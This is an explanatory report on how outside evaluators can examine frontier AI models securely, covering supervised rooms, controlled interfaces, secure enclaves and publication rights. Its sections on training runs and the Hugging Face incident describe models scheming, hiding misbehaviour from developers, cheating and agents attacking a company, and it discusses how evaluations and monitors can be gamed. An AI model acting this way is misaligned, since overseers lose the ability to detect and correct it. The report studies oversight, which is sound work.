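Google supported the project, though the authors say the views aren't necessarily Google's. They call the ratings indicative and base them on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents they cite did not involve evaluators. The closest case is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That case supports keeping weights on a controlled machine, but it provides little evidence about what happens on such a machine. The authors also excluded access by regulators and the police, so the matrix doesn't cover legal powers to demand the weights.

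All the categories describe harm to the developer or the public. A larger omission is the risk that a developer learns the evaluator's secret tests. Two of the recommended controls, session logging and a review of query patterns, would make that easier.

### The evaluator's secrets

Bucknall and colleagues give this conflict a precise form. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

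P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅.

The problem is mutual if the owner also needs something that the evaluator wants to hide, so that P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅ as well. Weights are the obvious example of the first overlap. The second is less direct, because a developer may not want to read the test questions but may still want assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling secrets safely. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions.

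Evaluators have two reasons to hide their test questions. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks can be dangerous in themselves, and questions that leak into training data distort later scores.

The size of the distortion is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a model can really answer a share p of the questions, and a random share f has leaked into its training, so that it now gets all of those right. It would have answered some of the leaked questions anyway, so it gains only on the remaining 1 − p of them. Its score becomes

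p + f(1 − p).

If p is 50 per cent and f is 20 per cent, the score rises to 60 per cent. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would prefer a low score and could train the model to refuse the leaked questions. The score would then fall to p(1 − f), or 40 per cent, although the model would be as dangerous as before on everything else.

An evaluator could look for leakage by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. With 100 old and 100 new questions, however, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 10. An evaluator would need nearly 400 questions of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so keeping the questions secret takes less work.

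Bucknall and colleagues show that benchmark makers take leakage seriously, though they don't measure how much it inflates scores in practice. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set. They withheld their fully hidden set because the questions would have passed through an interface that OpenAI ran.

Most proposals for secure audits protect only the developer, according to the position paper. One of its examples is the 2024 paper on black-box audits by Casper and colleagues, which Bucknall co-wrote. Early enclave pilots are a partial exception. Evaluators have little power to demand more protection, because developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw if they dislike the terms.

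Secrecy creates problems for both outsiders and developers. Outsiders can't check the quality of a test they can't see. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, with more openness for less sensitive subjects. Developers can also help only with methods they know about. After one early audit, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, which is a real drawback when an evaluation lasts a week.

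### Falsified results

A developer could cheat without seeing any of the test questions by giving evaluators one version of the model and customers another. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from steering wheel position, speed and other signals, and ran their emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer could do this more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the servers itself.

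Customers sometimes get a different model from the one they expect. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that offered Meta's open Llama models as a service. At 11 of the 31 access points tested, the answers differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. A company may compress a model to save money, so this doesn't prove deceit. The auditors could detect the differences only because they had the original weights, and an outside evaluator of a closed model has nothing comparable.

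Evaluators can also falsify results. An evaluator who hopes for more work from the developer may leave out an embarrassing finding, and one who wants attention may exaggerate it. If the test is secret, the developer will struggle to prove that the finding is wrong.

### Does deeper access always mean greater risk?

The matrix cannot settle this question because it rates types of access without the controls around them. For example, an evaluator with white-box access might work on an offline machine in the developer's building, where staff supervise the work and review everything that leaves, while a customer can send unlimited queries to the public API.

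If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each and the reviewers let out one megabyte of notes and results a day, smuggling out the weights in those notes would take a million days, or about 2,700 years. If the supervision failed and somebody walked out with the weights on a storage drive, the developer would lose them all at once. The API customer has no known way to get the full weights.

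For distillation, the order is reversed. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's allegation contained 1,000 word pieces of about four bytes, they would make 64 gigabytes of training text. That much text would take about 175 years to leave the supervised room. Over the API, it would come to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that such queries tend to look plausible one at a time, and that the suspicious pattern may emerge only across many requests.

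The room does worst at protecting secrets small enough to remember, such as a model's width, a clever feature of its architecture, or a planned release date. Reviewing files won't stop an evaluator from leaving with these in memory, so the developer has to rely on a contract and on choosing trustworthy people.

Giving evaluators deeper access in a clean room adds a new risk to those the developer already takes by offering an API. But evaluators often need more than an ordinary customer account, and the realistic alternative to a clean room may be remote black-box access to a model without refusals or filters. A stolen password to that kind of account would work from anywhere, whereas a password to the clean room's offline machine works only inside the building.

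## Supervised rooms, embedded evaluators and controlled interfaces

A developer has two fairly simple ways to let outsiders examine its models without handing over the weights. It can bring the evaluators into a building it controls, or it can run their analyses for them without giving them direct access. These arrangements need no special hardware, but they depend on people keeping their promises, and they give the developer considerable control over what the evaluators see and what they can tell the public.

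### Inside a supervised room

Before a visit, the developer checks who the evaluators are and whom else they work for, and the evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) gives the terms for one such visit. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wants to send, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

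In a supervised room, evaluators work on the developer's machines. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026 to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that both researchers had an escort on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices "never left the premises".

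A stricter room also has no connection to outside networks. An evaluator who needs a software library or a set of test questions gives it to the developer's staff, who scan it for malware and load it. The lack of a connection makes it hard to send the weights anywhere, but handing over the questions gives the staff a chance to copy them.

The machines log what the evaluator does, so that the developer can spot an attempt to copy weights and both sides can settle disputes about what happened. The logs also record the tests, so a developer who reads them can see what the evaluator tested. One compromise would be to encrypt the full log and leave the key with a third party, who would release it only if the developer had grounds to suspect theft.

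When evaluators want to take notes or results out, a reviewer reads each file and releases it, blacks out parts or refuses. That works for a page of text but not for a recording of a model's internal activity. The 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, for example, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every word piece it reads. At two bytes per number, that is about 262 kilobytes per word piece, or 262 megabytes for a 1,000-piece prompt. No reviewer could tell by reading such a file whether somebody had hidden weights in it. With a limit of one megabyte a day, an evaluator would be unable to take out the activity for even four word pieces. Evaluators therefore have to do all their analysis of the model's internals inside the room and take out only their conclusions.

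When the evaluation ends, the developer cancels the evaluators' logins and wipes their working files. Evaluators have reason to object to immediate deletion, because they may need the files if the developer later disputes a finding. The two sides could agree to keep a sealed copy on the premises for about a year.

### The New York Times inspection

Such an arrangement can go wrong even without bad intentions, as one inspection of OpenAI's training data shows. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its lawyers wanted to search the training data for Times articles. OpenAI gave lawyers and experts for the Times and the New York Daily News two virtual machines (simulated computers, which OpenAI controlled) to run their searches on.

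The newspapers' lawyers wrote in a November 2024 letter to the court that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month. They wrote that OpenAI engineers erased the search data on one of the machines on 14 November. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers said that nobody could use the recovered files to work out where the newspapers' articles had gone into OpenAI's models, and that their experts had to redo a week's work. They said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional.

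OpenAI gave the court a different account. It said the newspapers had asked it to change a machine's configuration, and that the change removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant only for temporary storage. It saw no reason to think any files were lost.

On either account, a change by OpenAI's engineers damaged the inspectors' work on a machine that OpenAI ran. The inspectors would have lost little if they had kept a backup in the same building, encrypted with a key only they held. Requiring both sides to approve changes to the machines would also help. The newspapers could at least complain to a judge, but an evaluator working under a voluntary agreement usually can't.

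### Clean teams

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Companies planning a merger have the same problem, because the deal may fall through after they have learned each other's prices and plans, and they would still be competitors. Competition law also limits what they can share before the deal closes.

Their usual solution is a clean team, often made up of outside lawyers and consultants. The team gives the managers only summaries, such as the total expected savings, after a lawyer has checked that these don't reveal individual prices or customers. If the deal fails, an employee who joined the team may have to stay out of sales or pricing jobs for some months.

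AI developers are adopting similar restrictions. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods".

Limiting each evaluator to one developer would be difficult in a field with so few specialists. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders are useful partly because they can pool rare expertise and spread it across several developers. A large accountancy firm can assign separate teams to competing clients and keep them apart, but a small non-profit may have only one or two people who can do the work. Apollo also notes that financial auditors routinely see secret information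 that could move share prices, and that chip factories handle the designs of competing customers. However, those industries have had much longer to work out the rules.

A developer could also use a clean team to protect the evaluator's tests. The employees who escort the visitors, read the logs and review the notes will learn something about the tests. If they have no part in training models and promise not to discuss the tests with colleagues who do, the test questions are less likely to end up in the next model's training data. The evaluator would still have to take the developer's word that the employees kept their promise.

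### Running the evaluator's code for them

The evaluator doesn't have to enter the building if the developer is willing to run outside code. With a controlled interface, the evaluator writes an analysis, and the developer runs it on the confidential material and returns only the results. The analysis can cover weights and internal activity as well as training data, so in principle this interface could provide the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe.

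OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration on a non-public training set. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, built the interface, PySyft, and the AI research group EleutherAI held the data and acted as the developer. The evaluator wanted to know whether the data contained information about certain biological agents. The partners chose three fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV, a common respiratory virus.

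The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents. They wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it to EleutherAI, which could ask for changes before running it. EleutherAI then inspected the results and released a summary, and the evaluator never saw the documents.

The program ranked documents with a standard search method called TF-IDF, which gives weight to words that are frequent in one document and rare in the rest. In its simplest form, the score of a word in a document is

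n × log(N/d),

where n is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. A word found in all 200,000 documents scores log(1), which is zero, however often it appears. A word found in only 20 of them has a factor of log(10,000), which is 4 with logarithms to base 10.

EleutherAI's collection held more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web pages. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had supplied a set with a lot of material about the three agents, so the partners knew which documents the search should find.

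| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |

The search did best on "subtilis", which OpenMined attributes to the word having fewer written variants. About nine in ten results for "RSV" were false positives, perhaps because the same letters can stand for other things. These errors mattered little here because the question was only whether the data contained the agents at all. But the evaluator could measure them only because someone had planted known documents. On a developer's real training set, nobody would know how many documents the search had missed, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure how well a method works before they send it.

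Controlled interfaces leak much less information than a visit does. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 8,000 answers carry at most one kilobyte, which is far too little to copy a training set. Even one bit can be valuable, though, because a publisher preparing a lawsuit might want to know only whether a particular book was in the data.

The interface gave the evaluator less protection. EleutherAI read the search program before running it, so a developer in the same position would learn exactly what the evaluator was looking for. The evaluator also had no proof that the program had run unchanged or on the promised data, a problem OpenMined left to future work. The partners both wanted the method to succeed and had no reason to cheat each other, but a commercial developer facing an unwelcome finding would have a reason to cheat.

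### Why evaluators want to see the training run

Outside evaluators mostly test models that are finished or nearly so. Apollo Research argues that relying on these tests could miss scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. Apollo reasons that a finished model could scheme undetected only if it never visibly misbehaved while its developers were able to observe it and its reasoning was too obscure for anyone to predict its behavior in other circumstances. Both conditions could hold at the end of training even if they did not hold earlier, because an intermediate version might scheme clumsily and further training might then teach it to hide this. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training.

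The post proposes three kinds of assessment. In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test saved versions of the model from different points in training. A data inspection examines what the model learned from, including the tasks it practised on and how the developer scored its answers. To limit how much data outsiders see, the developer could share only the data used in training between two versions that behave very differently, or data from an old training run. It could also run the evaluator's search instructions itself and return the scores, much as in the OpenMined demonstration.

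In a process review, the developer lists the problems it noticed during training and what it did about each of them. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each attempted fix has a 40 per cent chance of removing a bad tendency, a 10 per cent chance of merely hiding it, and a 50 per cent chance of changing nothing. The developer keeps trying until the tendency disappears from view. The attempts that change nothing drop out, so the tendency ends up hidden with probability

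0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20 per cent.

If each problem that comes up during training had, for illustration, a 20 per cent chance of staying hidden, then with ten unrelated problems the chance that at least one stays hidden would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The finished model looks clean whether or not a problem remains, but a log of fixes would at least let an evaluator see whether the developer had patched one problem or fifty.

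Apollo recommends doing the analysis on machines the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave, which protects material that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data. For secrets short enough to remember, it suggests only non-disclosure agreements. Deeper inspections reveal more of these secrets, because an evaluator can't make sense of training records without knowing how the developer trains its models.

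Internal use raises a similar concern. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that a company's staff may use a model before the public can, and that some evaluators argue a check at the end of development comes too late to catch what the model does during that use.

Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to gain from demand for them. It also admits that nobody has yet seen a model scheme in this sustained way outside experiments, and that nobody is sure how to test for it even with perfect access. Its argument is a better reason to try the method on old or partial training runs, as Apollo suggests, than to expect evaluators to find anything in particular.

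### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood had an early chance to work with internal records after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This inquiry was separate from the monitoring pilot. According to Reuters, OpenAI and the researchers first planned two days on site, but the work grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

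The three researchers had at most 18 person-days in the building. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report describes as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this and concludes that the study was far from complete. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the quotation is the researchers' own.

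The missing transcripts are the more serious problem, because they limit what an evaluator can conclude from the rest. If an evaluator picks 1,000 transcripts at random and none shows misbehaviour, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. (At exactly 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.) If the developer picks the 1,000, the evaluator can't draw that conclusion, even if the developer acted in good faith and sent the files that were easiest to find. The evaluator needs a complete index of the records and the right to choose from it. At OpenAI the researchers happened to notice what was missing, and later praised the access they eventually got.

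### Promises and agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring them in too, with "employee level" access, as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Evaluators soon published their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to choose evaluators who have no other significant business with them and keep full editorial control. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise. The evaluators should be able to describe their methods, their access and the terms of the arrangement, and to speak directly to the company's board. They should be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if they report something unflattering. Their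 access should equal that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

According to Reuters, more than 200 researchers eventually signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Transluce's chief executive also signed, as did other people whose organisations would do the evaluating.

OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of the statement.

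| Evaluator | What it examines | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, intermediate versions, training data and monitoring records; conversations with approved employees |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire's own analysis software; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
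| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; METR chooses what to pursue within these limits |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |

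OpenAI says the evaluators get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data where the work requires it. This is much more access than a week with a public interface. Apollo and METR will also both see intermediate versions, which meets part of Apollo's request.

The evaluators still have much less access than employees do. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI will decide on any request for more. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees can tell an evaluator what the evaluator has failed to ask about.

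OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. However, if an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make an employee with something awkward to report hesitate.

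Goodfire is an odd member of the group because its assignment, Mowshowitz thinks, looks like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a project meant mainly for the developer's own researchers gives the public less of an independent check.

### Who decides what gets published

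Developers have traditionally had the final say over what outside evaluators publish. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require evaluators to get written approval before they publish anything. They also classify as confidential the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work on those models, and the terms of the contract. An evaluator bound by all of these clauses would need OpenAI's permission to disclose the restrictions it had accepted.

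METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the company's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. A legal team may be looking for trade secrets, but a communications team usually works to protect the company's reputation.

A developer that can block reports can mislead readers even if every published report is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and three independent teams each have an 80 per cent chance of finding it. If all three can publish, the chance that readers hear about the flaw is more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.2³). If the developer blocks every report that mentions the flaw, readers never hear about it, and there is a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one team misses it and publishes a clean report.

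In September both companies seemed ready to give up this power. Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". OpenAI also published principles for outside assessments, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Another person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

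Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them until the two sides knew each other better. In September, Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said the details of access and reporting were still open. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It would remove confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

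That last right was missing from the monitoring pilot in the summer. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Judging by the terms that two other evaluators have made public, the November agreements would have given them more freedom. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the deal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. To publish something an employee said, Apollo must either confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI, which OpenAI calls an attestation (unrelated to hardware attestation). If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can tell readers so.

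Transluce has similar rights, except that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will test at least one such model, and the results will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report without redactions. The public therefore won't learn from Transluce about the models that outsiders know least about.

Developers have good reasons to read a report before it is published. Evaluators can't forget what they have learned about how a model was trained, so checking the final text is the last chance to keep that information from competitors. A report on a weakness in a monitoring system could help an attacker if it came out before the weakness was fixed. Outsiders also make mistakes about complicated systems they have known for only a few weeks, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body,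 stresses how much better internal teams know their own models. Evaluators accept part of this case, since the AI Evaluator Forum would allow time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property, privacy and security.

These reasons justify delaying publication, removing particular details and giving the developer a chance to correct errors, but they do not seem to justify letting the developer approve the conclusions. An evaluator can reject corrections that are wrong, and a developer that still disagrees can publish a reply.

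Narrow redaction rights wouldn't end the disputes, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, how a developer rewards its model during training may be valuable to a competitor and also explain why the model cheats. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Transluce can take these disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, which Transluce describes as independent but is still part of the organisation being examined.

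Evaluators may also hold back without any request from the developer. METR and Redwood said their report on the Hugging Face attack left out nothing important to their conclusions, apart from edits to its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. But they also said they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A contract that guarantees editorial control doesn't remove that pressure if the developer can decline to invite the evaluator back.

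Transluce has promised to publish its requests for access, including the ones OpenAI turns down. Readers will be able to compare what the evaluators asked to see with what they saw, and they will know if a developer refused an obvious request.

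## Secure enclaves and proof of what was run

Supervised rooms and controlled interfaces leave evaluators relying on the developer's word about which program ran and on which model. Secure enclaves can replace some of that trust with evidence. As MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains, the user gets verifiable information from the chip itself instead of from the chip's operator. (TEE, short for trusted execution environment, is the technical name for an enclave, and MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

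### How attestation works

Suppose an evaluator sends secret test questions to a program on someone else's server. The server's owner could read the questions in memory, or run a different program and send back invented results. Trask and colleagues describe these as failures of privacy and of veracity.

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The chip uses them to derive a private key and a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private one, and the chip maker publishes certificates to confirm which public keys belong to its genuine chips.

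Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. That key disappears when the enclave stops. The server's owner can still copy the memory, but the copy should be unreadable. Large AI models also need an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU). Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference describes two ways to include one. The accelerator can have enclave features of its own, or an enclave on the ordinary processor can act as a bridge to it.

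The evaluator also needs to know what software the enclave is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the software changes at all. One common way to combine the fingerprints is

M_new = H(M_old, L),

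where H is the hash function, L is the next layer and M_old is the fingerprint of everything loaded so far. If somebody changes one character of the operating system, every later value of M changes too. They can't repair the damage by adjusting a later layer, because nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

The chip signs a report containing the measurements. The owner could save a signed report while the approved software was running, swap the software and then show the old report. To prevent this, the evaluator sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and checks that the signed report contains it.

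The owner could also show a genuine report from one machine and direct the questions to another. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in the report, so the evaluator can set up an encrypted channel that ends inside that enclave. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that protected a chat from a laptop to a GPU enclave. The researchers had to build it themselves because they found no existing code that covered the whole route.

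A measurement is only useful to someone who knows which software it stands for. With reproducible builds, the software's makers publish the source code and arrange the build so that everyone who compiles it gets an identical file. The evaluator, or someone they trust, can then compile the software, work out the expected measurement and compare it with the report. A single honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The evaluator releases the questions only if the signature, the nonce and every measurement are correct.

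*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, explains that users must still trust the chip maker not to have built in a backdoor, to keep its root keys safe and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of software because they are closed source. Trask and colleagues answer that every customer gets the same version of these layers, so an operator can't alter them for one victim.

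The primer also points out that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". A program with a bug that prints the secret questions would pass every check. The software also takes its measurements as each layer loads, so a later change in memory would go unnoticed unless something measured it again. Trask and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they speculate that if a model under test tampered with its sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt.

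### The double-blind protocol

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the server's owner. In an evaluation, two customers share the enclave, and each keeps secrets from the other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could start an enclave with a short program that accepts two balances, outputs which is larger and then deletes everything. Both would read the program and check the attestation before entering their balances.

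This works for the millionaires because neither minds showing the other the program, but a developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, and so may an evaluator's analysis code. The protocol therefore lets each side black out parts of its code, while software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The other side doesn't learn what the hidden lines calculate, but it knows that they can't send anything out.

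The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and the analysis code.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test to work with.
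5. Each party uploads its real material and its partly hidden code.
6. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to the recipients they have agreed on.

OpenMined's PySyft, the software behind the training-data search at EleutherAI, manages the submissions and approvals.

The list of permitted functions leaves hidden code one way to leak a secret, which is to encode it in the results that the enclave releases. For example, if the evaluator's code can read the weights, it could write some of them into the last digits of a table of scores. Protecting the weights therefore also requires limits on what the results may contain. The developer's hidden code can't leak the questions this way if only the evaluator receives the results.

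### The rehearsal with GPT-2

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 rehearsal with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an H100, the first NVIDIA GPU to support this kind of protection.

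The parties agreed on the computation and approved it during a call of about 28 minutes, which included 71 seconds of waiting for the transfer, the run and the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the same run as taking "under two hours", which is accurate but suggests a much larger test.

Neither side in the rehearsal had secrets to protect, and five questions are too few to learn anything useful about a model. The enclave also left the model's architecture visible, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would be a serious disclosure for a closed model. Still, the rehearsal showed that a government body and a developer could agree on a computation and have an enclave enforce the agreement. The participants saw more technical detail than they wanted and suggested a simple sign, like the padlock in a web browser.

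### Gemini and the unseen questions

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and it ran on one H100 GPU in an Intel enclave in Google's own cloud.

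AVERI ran the first test, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its own staff then judged. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test, using its own secret prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

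The trial is an advance on the rehearsal because each side entrusted material it valued to the enclave. Trask and colleagues report neither the number of prompts nor any scores, so readers learn that the arrangement worked but not how safe the model was. Although the evaluators had secrecy, they saw only the model's answers and had no more access to its workings than an ordinary customer.

The paper describes several weaknesses. Gemini's software included proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones was too much work for the project, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the list of permitted functions. Google told AVERI about this in advance, and AVERI accepted it. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders can't reproduce its builds exactly because the process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify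 the attestation reports.

These weaknesses compound because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied code that AVERI couldn't read and verified the reports. AVERI therefore relied on Google for much of the evidence that Google couldn't see its questions. There is no sign that Google abused that position, and the setup probably prevents prompts from accidentally entering training data, but it is much weaker protection against a developer that wants to cheat. A neutral cloud company and an independent verifier would improve it. Microsoft already served as a separate host in the 2024 rehearsal.

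Hardware size was another limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 H100s just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as their next goal. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could reveal proprietary information about the model.

Of the paper's 30 authors, 23 work for Google or OpenMined, and Andrew Trask is affiliated with both. The others come from AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute, which all took part in the evaluation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also acknowledges early funding from Google. No independent party has reported trying to break the setup. More tests may follow, since NIST has begun working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both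 developers and data owners, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

Attestation also can't show what is running on machines outside the enclave. Google supplied the weights for the test, and the attestation doesn't show that Google uses the same weights to answer its customers.

### A glass box

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argued that evaluators need both to see inside a model and to keep their tests secret. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an enclave that would allow both. The paper calls the design "de facto glass-box" because evaluators could study the model's internal activity but not take the weights.

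An enclave would hold the model. Evaluators would work through an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", a standard set of operations that return useful signals about the model without revealing its weights. Anything they wanted to take out would pass through a controlled exit called a "governed egress pipeline".

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has published a closely related design with four main operations. Imagine an evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding knowledge of dangerous viruses:

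- Activation capture records the numbers inside the model while it reads a question. The evaluator can compare its activity on questions about viruses and about ordinary biology.
- Representation steering changes those numbers during a run, to see whether the model then gives an answer it had withheld.
- Expert-routing analysis applies to models made up of many specialised parts, and shows which parts handle each word.
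- Input gradients can guide a search for a question that draws out the hidden knowledge.

The four operations don't include fine-tuning, which is part of what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. An evaluator limited to these operations couldn't check whether brief retraining brings the hidden knowledge back.

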